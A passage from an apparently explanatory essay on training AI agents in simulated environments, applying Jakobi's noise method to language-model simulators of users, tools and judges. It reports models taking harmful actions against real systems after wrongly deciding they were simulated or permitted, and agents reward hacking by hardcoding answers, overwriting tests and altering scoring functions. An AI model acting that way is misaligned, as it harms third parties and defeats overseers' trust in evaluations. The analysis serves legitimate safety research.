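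This is more worrying than the example with an average of 45, in which the controller simply misjudged where it was. Mythos 5 could identify each piece of evidence correctly when it saw it separately, but its conclusion hardly affected what it did. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and suspects that the model's own earlier actions contributed to it. The model stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of the task's limits came immediately before its next step, but only 40% of the time when the same reminder came three steps earlier.

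The other incidents were different. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later recognised a real company and stopped, but it did so in only 5.5% of the runs that Anthropic restarted from that point. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the target was real did not change its behaviour, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced the share of runs in which it acted against the target from 69% to 23%. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as a simulation, but it also treated outside systems as part of the exercise. Recognising reality would not have been enough for these last two models, because they were wrong about what they were allowed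 to do.

To study the behaviour on a larger scale, Anthropic built a simulated version of the situation. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way. In about a quarter of Mythos 5's harmful runs, it accepted that the systems were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors. The models were right that they were in a simulation, and the program that ran the tests was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use.

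Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suggests that training may have made the models too ready to conclude that they were in a simulation. Many of their training environments were simulated, so that conclusion was usually correct there. Such a starting assumption could outweigh strong evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a model initially assigns a 1% chance to its situation being real, then sees evidence twenty times as likely in reality as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, that chance rises only to about 17%. Adding random variation to the simulated environments would not correct the starting assumption, because they would all still be simulations.

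The incidents show that it is unsafe to rely on a model to behave well whenever it is in the real world, because it may misjudge where it is or continue anyway. They don't show that noise fails as a defence, because Anthropic did not compare models trained with and without random variation, and the models were not exploiting an error in a simulator's physics.

Anthropic had more success changing what the models do than changing what they can recognise. It continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with a wider range of environments designed to teach it appropriate limits. In some of these, the task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting failure. The model's average score for biased reasoning in simulated scenarios fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is the most biased. The released version of Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. A model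 that respects the same limits in simulation and in reality does not have to know which one it is in, but Anthropic could test this only in simulated scenarios.

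## Can the method be applied to general-purpose AI systems?

Unlike Jakobi's controllers, which each did one task, a general-purpose AI system does many. Today it is usually a large language model acting as an agent, which browses websites, runs programs and exchanges messages with people. Agents trained by reinforcement learning need to practise, but real websites and customers are slow, expensive and easy to harm, so researchers increasingly use another language model to simulate the website, the office software or the customer. Such a simulator is a forward model, and an agent can exploit its errors just as any other controller can.

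A designer applying Jakobi's method to such an agent would have to follow the same three steps as for a robot, starting by choosing a base set.

### What would the base set contain?

The base set for the T-maze had just three entries, one for the robot's movement and two for its sensors. An everyday office task could need many more. If an agent has to arrange a meeting with a client next week, book a room and send the invitation, the designer's list might begin with how the calendar stores events, how the booking system handles clashes and how the email program sends messages. But the client may be in another time zone, or may reply "Tuesday works" without saying which Tuesday. A colleague's calendar may look empty because that colleague never fills it in. Someone else may be willing to give up a slot for this client but not for another. The title of the invitation may reveal a deal to people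 who can see the calendar but shouldn't know about the deal.

All of these belong on the list, because an agent that ignores them will sometimes fail, and the list could easily be longer. Leaving out the rare ones would remove much of the difficulty of office work, which lies in the exceptions. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) calls such work "simple-task/complex-environment", because each step takes little reasoning but the agent has to cope with many tools and unusual cases. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) points out that calls to outside tools also change data that matters but that the agent can't observe directly. Cancelling a meeting, for example, might also release the room and notify ten people.

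Jakobi would reply that complicated behaviour can require only a simple base set, as in his imagined longer maze. This is true of some computer tasks. A coding agent mostly needs a file system and a program that runs code, and the designer can supply real ones on an isolated computer, so there is no model of them that could be wrong. The greater difficulty is that a general-purpose agent needs a sufficient base set for every task its users might give it, and nobody has a list of those tasks.

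Using a language model as the simulator seems to avoid the need for a list, but nobody has specified which of the model's predictions are accurate enough to count as the base set. A designer who doesn't know that can't randomise everything else. *False Prophets* (2026) describes a language model that simulates a computer terminal by predicting what it would print next, given the agent's command and the preceding text on the screen. The model is less reliable than a virtual machine but adapts to new situations much more easily. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses one model to simulate seven kinds of environment, including terminals, websites and Android phones.

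### Agents trained in simulated environments

Agents can nevertheless learn useful behaviour in these simulators. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on recordings of agents to predict the result of each action. The model uses short text descriptions instead of a web page's full code, and retrieves similar recorded cases before each prediction. Much like Jakobi, they argue that training doesn't require a perfectly realistic environment, as long as the simulated experience is varied, is informative and gets cause and effect right.

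They tested the resulting agents on three benchmarks. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged here over three agent models and two learning algorithms.

| Benchmark | Trained in the actual environment | Trained only in the simulator | Simulator first, then some actual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 64.2 | 62.5 | 70.2 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 69.5 | 63.9 | 70.9 |
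| Using websites (WebArena) | 6.4 | 11.8 | 12.2 |

Training in the actual environment took 80,000 steps there, compared with 5,000 for the agents in the last column. Agents trained only in the simulator did slightly worse at shopping and household tasks. They did better on WebArena, where the actual environment is difficult to reset and rarely gives a reward, although they still failed most tasks. (The paper's text puts their success rate there above 30%, but its results table gives 9.1% to 14.5%.)

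None of these agents failed as completely as the Doom controllers trained at low temperature. But the table omits the agents' scores inside the simulator, so it can't show how much they exploited the simulator's errors.

Li, Inan and colleagues had OpenAI's model o4-mini simulate office programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and email. Agents trained in this simulator solved 64.7% of tasks that involved two programs and 34.5% of tasks that involved three. Agents trained in the benchmark's actual environment solved 60.8% and 28.6%. The researchers suggest that training in the simulator worked better because the feedback was more helpful. When an action failed, the actual environment displayed a fixed, brief message, while the simulator's message might include the reason, such as a meeting that clashed with a lunch break.

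These explanations are an artefact by Jakobi's definition, because the actual environment doesn't provide them. He would have made them unreliable, and the agents might then have learned less. Evidently an artefact can help a controller learn without the controller depending on it afterwards, and his method doesn't allow for this.

### A simulated customer who gives in too easily

The next step is to find the simulator's artefacts and vary them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shop trains an agent to settle complaints about broken goods. The agent can offer a voucher, which takes one message, or arrange a replacement, which takes several steps and fails 20% of the time. Its score is the percentage of complaints it settles. A language model plays the customers and accepts a voucher 95% of the time, whereas real customers accept one 30% of the time.

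| Agent's strategy | Complaints settled in simulation | Complaints settled in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Always offer a voucher | 95% | 30% |
| Always arrange a replacement | 80% | 80% |

Training will favour the vouchers even if the designer randomises the customers' names, products, tone and wording. The same model still generates the responses to offers, and the customers still tend to accept. Offering a voucher settles about 95% of complaints in every version, so the fault is a shared error.

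The designer has to vary the customers' willingness to accept a voucher. If some customers never accept one, the voucher strategy falls below 80% once they make up more than 16% of all customers. This assumes that the model always refuses when it plays these customers. If half of them accept anyway, their share has to exceed a third for the strategy to fall below 80%.

The fault is easy to repair once the designer notices it, but a simulated customer who accepts a voucher doesn't look like a mistake. Repairing this fault may also expose another. An agent with memory can offer everyone a voucher and arrange a replacement only for those who object. This works very well if simulated customers wait for a better offer, but real customers may leave after the first. The designer would then have to vary the simulated customers' patience too.

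Simulated customers do have faults of this kind. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people playing customers of an airline or an online shop with 31 language models playing the same roles with the same agent. OpenAI's GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% for people. Simulated customers also tended to give all the necessary details at once and rarely accused the agent of anything. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, and succeeded in 77.8% of tasks with the easiest one.

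### What happens when researchers vary the simulated user?

*LOGIGEN* (2026) includes a direct test of added randomness. The researchers trained two customer-service agents with DeepSeek-V3.2 playing the customer. They set the customer's temperature to 0.1 for one agent, which made the customer's replies predictable, and to 1.0 for the other. The agent with the predictable customer earned higher scores in training. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, this agent's score on shopping tasks rose for the first 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply, although its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The agent trained at 1.0 held steady or improved with both customers and eventually overtook the other.

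The falling score is good evidence that the agent learned to exploit its simulated customer and that randomness helped prevent this. However, as in Ha and Schmidhuber's Doom experiment, most of the increase in temperature restored the model's own randomness. The researchers report curves for one agent at each setting and tested neither with people. If GPT-4.1 also gives in too easily, both agents could have exploited that without losing points.

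Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested assistants with people. They trained copies of a small assistant (three billion parameters) against different simulated users, all derived from the same language model. Other AI models then compared each trained assistant with the original on 1,024 real users' conversations.

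| Simulated user during training | Win rate against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Model told to play a user | 55.4% |
| As above, but with a real user's opening message | 59.9% |
| Model given a random persona | 61.3% |
| Model trained on real users' messages | 68.4% |

The random personas, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers, are a form of between-trial variation, because each lasts for a whole conversation. They worked better than the plain instruction, but the assistant trained with personas won only 51% of its comparisons with the one trained on real opening messages, which is within the margin of error. Training the simulator on real messages helped much more. Using a larger model as the simulator brought no significant improvement when it played personas, but raised the win rate to 75% when it was trained on real messages.

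The researchers then asked 283 people to write something with two assistants side by side. Training with the plain instruction had raised the assistant's score with its own simulated user from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but people preferred it to the original only 50.6% of the time, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic user 58.1% of the time. The researchers did not include the persona version in this test, so nobody knows whether its gains would have carried over to people.

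### How wrong is the simulated customer?

Jakobi's remaining step is to vary the base set enough to cover the simulator's errors, which requires a rough idea of their size. For a robot, the designer can estimate this by running the motors and measuring the result. For simulated customers, the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues gives an idea of what measuring the errors involves. The researchers collected three human conversations for each of 165 tasks. These covered only two kinds of customer service, and the participants were mostly English-speaking Americans playing a role. The ranking of the simulators largely held when the researchers changed the agent, which is encouraging. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, and the agent may come to treat customers in ways that no participant experienced.

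The researchers combined their measurements into an index from 0 to 100. People scored 92.7 when compared with other people, and the best simulator scored 76.0. The gap shows that the simulators are inaccurate, but it doesn't show what range of variation would cover the error.

A designer also cannot adjust one property of a simulated person and be sure the rest will stay the same. Jakobi could widen a simulated corridor without affecting the light sensors, but an instruction to be less polite may also change how much a simulated customer reveals. In a small test on 50 tasks, the researchers gave GPT-5-mini a persona that took their findings into account. Some aspects of its behaviour became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the average difference between the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers rose from 18 to 29 percentage points.

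Simulators may not cover real behaviour even if they err in opposite directions. The study included four models trained to imitate people or play roles, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with real customers. A designer could mix them with the overly cooperative models to bring the average success rate close to 63.6%. But the researchers attribute the low rates to the models not following their instructions. One of them, for example, sometimes began by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The mixture could therefore match the average for real customers even if none of its simulated customers behaved like a real one.

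### Judges as a second model to exploit

A training program must also judge how well the agent did. For open-ended work, developers often use another language model as the judge, or a reward model, which is a neural network trained to predict human ratings. This gives the agent a second model whose errors it can exploit, and those errors may not be independent of the simulator's. In Li, Inan and colleagues' experiment, o4-mini both simulated the office programs and judged whether the agent had completed the task. If o4-mini wrongly predicts that a file was saved, it may well count the file as saved when it awards the score.

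Averaging several judges, like averaging several world models, reduces only the errors they don't share. Zhou, Sun and colleagues' results suggest that judges share many of their errors, so averaging would probably leave much of the error in place. For each of the twelve general-purpose models they list, from six companies, ratings of the agent differed from people's by an average of between 22% and 28% of the scale, compared with about 3% between different groups of people. The researchers looked most closely at GPT-5.1, which overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the scale but was slightly too strict about whether the task was complete. The other models generally showed similar patterns.

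Suh and colleagues trained their assistants on the average score of two judges from different companies. They didn't train any with a single judge, so we can't tell from their results whether the second judge reduced exploitation. The judges can't be the main reason that one assistant failed to improve with people, because the more successful assistant was trained with the same judges. For the comparisons on real users' conversations, they used three other models as judges, since an assistant can adapt to the quirks of the judges that train it. A new panel can reveal quirks peculiar to the old one, but not errors that both share.

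Replacing the judge with a fixed rule avoids some of these problems but creates others. In Zhou, Sun and colleagues' study, the automatic score depends on whether the shop's or airline's database ends up in the correct state. The human customers rated 71% of the cases scored as failures as successful, and a third of those scored as successes as partly successful at best. The customers may be wrong in some of these cases, since they can't see the database. But an agent trained on the rule alone isn't rewarded for improving the rest of the customer's experience.

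### Where the conditions may hold

The method looks much more promising for narrow tasks whose outcomes a program can check. Suppose an agent has to write a program that sorts lists, and the training system always tests it on the same ten lists. The agent could write a program that stores the ten correct answers and never sorts anything. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that agents do write expected answers into their programs. If the designer generates new lists for every test, stored answers become useless. In this task, the agent's code runs on a real computer, the artefact (the fixed set of lists) is easy to identify, and a trusted sorting program can supply the correct answer for any list.

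Random lists won't help if the agent can change the test itself. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites cases in which models overwrote tests or altered the function that calculates the score. An altered function can give full marks whichever list is used, so the designer has to prevent the agent from editing the scoring function.

*LOGIGEN* extends checkable outcomes to office and customer-service work by turning business rules into more than 2,000 working databases, each of which rejects changes that break the rules. An agent succeeds only if the final database exactly matches the correct one, apart from details such as timestamps. The databases and rules are real software, so the customer is the main thing left to simulate. On a customer-service benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model improved from 40.7% to 79.5% after training on these tasks. The benchmark's customers are simulated too,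 so this is stronger evidence that the agent learned to follow rules and use databases than that it learned to deal with people.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct application of Jakobi's approach. It studies agents that have to choose the right software tool for a request, using 22 kinds of disturbance collected from bug reports and published research. These include misspelt requests, two tools with the same name, misleading information about a tool's cost or speed, and tools that fail when called. Bug reports are a practical way to find artefacts because they record where tidy training examples differ from real use.

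The researchers then trained a model with three billion parameters on examples that contained 16 of the 22 disturbances. They left out the six kinds of tool failure to see whether the benefits would extend to them.

| Test | Trained on tidy examples | Trained on disturbed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy tasks | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| All disturbed tasks | 40.4% | 46.3% |
| Tasks with tool failures only | About 32% | About 41% |

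The model handled tool failures better even though its training examples contained none. The researchers attribute this to persistence, since the model was less likely to give up after a failed call. Jakobi's argument concerns only features that the designer varies, so it doesn't predict this improvement.

In a further comparison, training helped more when it included the kind of disturbance used in the test. When tools had misleading descriptions or names, the model trained on tidy examples chose correctly 18.8% of the time. Training on other kinds of disturbance raised this to 23.0%, and including misleading descriptions and names in training raised it to 30.3%. The other disturbances alone therefore produced over a third of the gain. The test also used the researchers' own list of disturbances, so it can't show how the model would handle a problem that nobody has reported.

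### What variation costs

Jakobi lost little by making implementation aspects useless to the controller, because his robot didn't need details such as the exact brightness of a wall to do its task. For an agent that works with language, almost every cue carries some information. An angry tone often means that a customer is about to leave, and a tool called "delete_all" probably deletes data. If the designer assigns tones and names at random, the agent will learn to ignore these useful cues.

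Suppose one agent chooses tools by their names and is right 90% of the time when the names are accurate, but only 20% of the time when they are misleading. Another agent ignores the names, reads the descriptions and is right 80% of the time in both cases. Randomising the names in training produces the second agent, which performs worse than the first unless more than one in seven real tools has a misleading name.

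A designer can largely avoid this problem by making names misleading in only some of the trials, so that the agent learns to weigh them against the descriptions. The right proportion depends on how often names mislead in real use, which the designer again has to estimate.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues found no such drop on tidy tasks, whether they disturbed all of the training examples or only half. But with just 199 tidy tasks, each score has a margin of error of about 6.5 percentage points, so they could easily have missed a drop of a few points.
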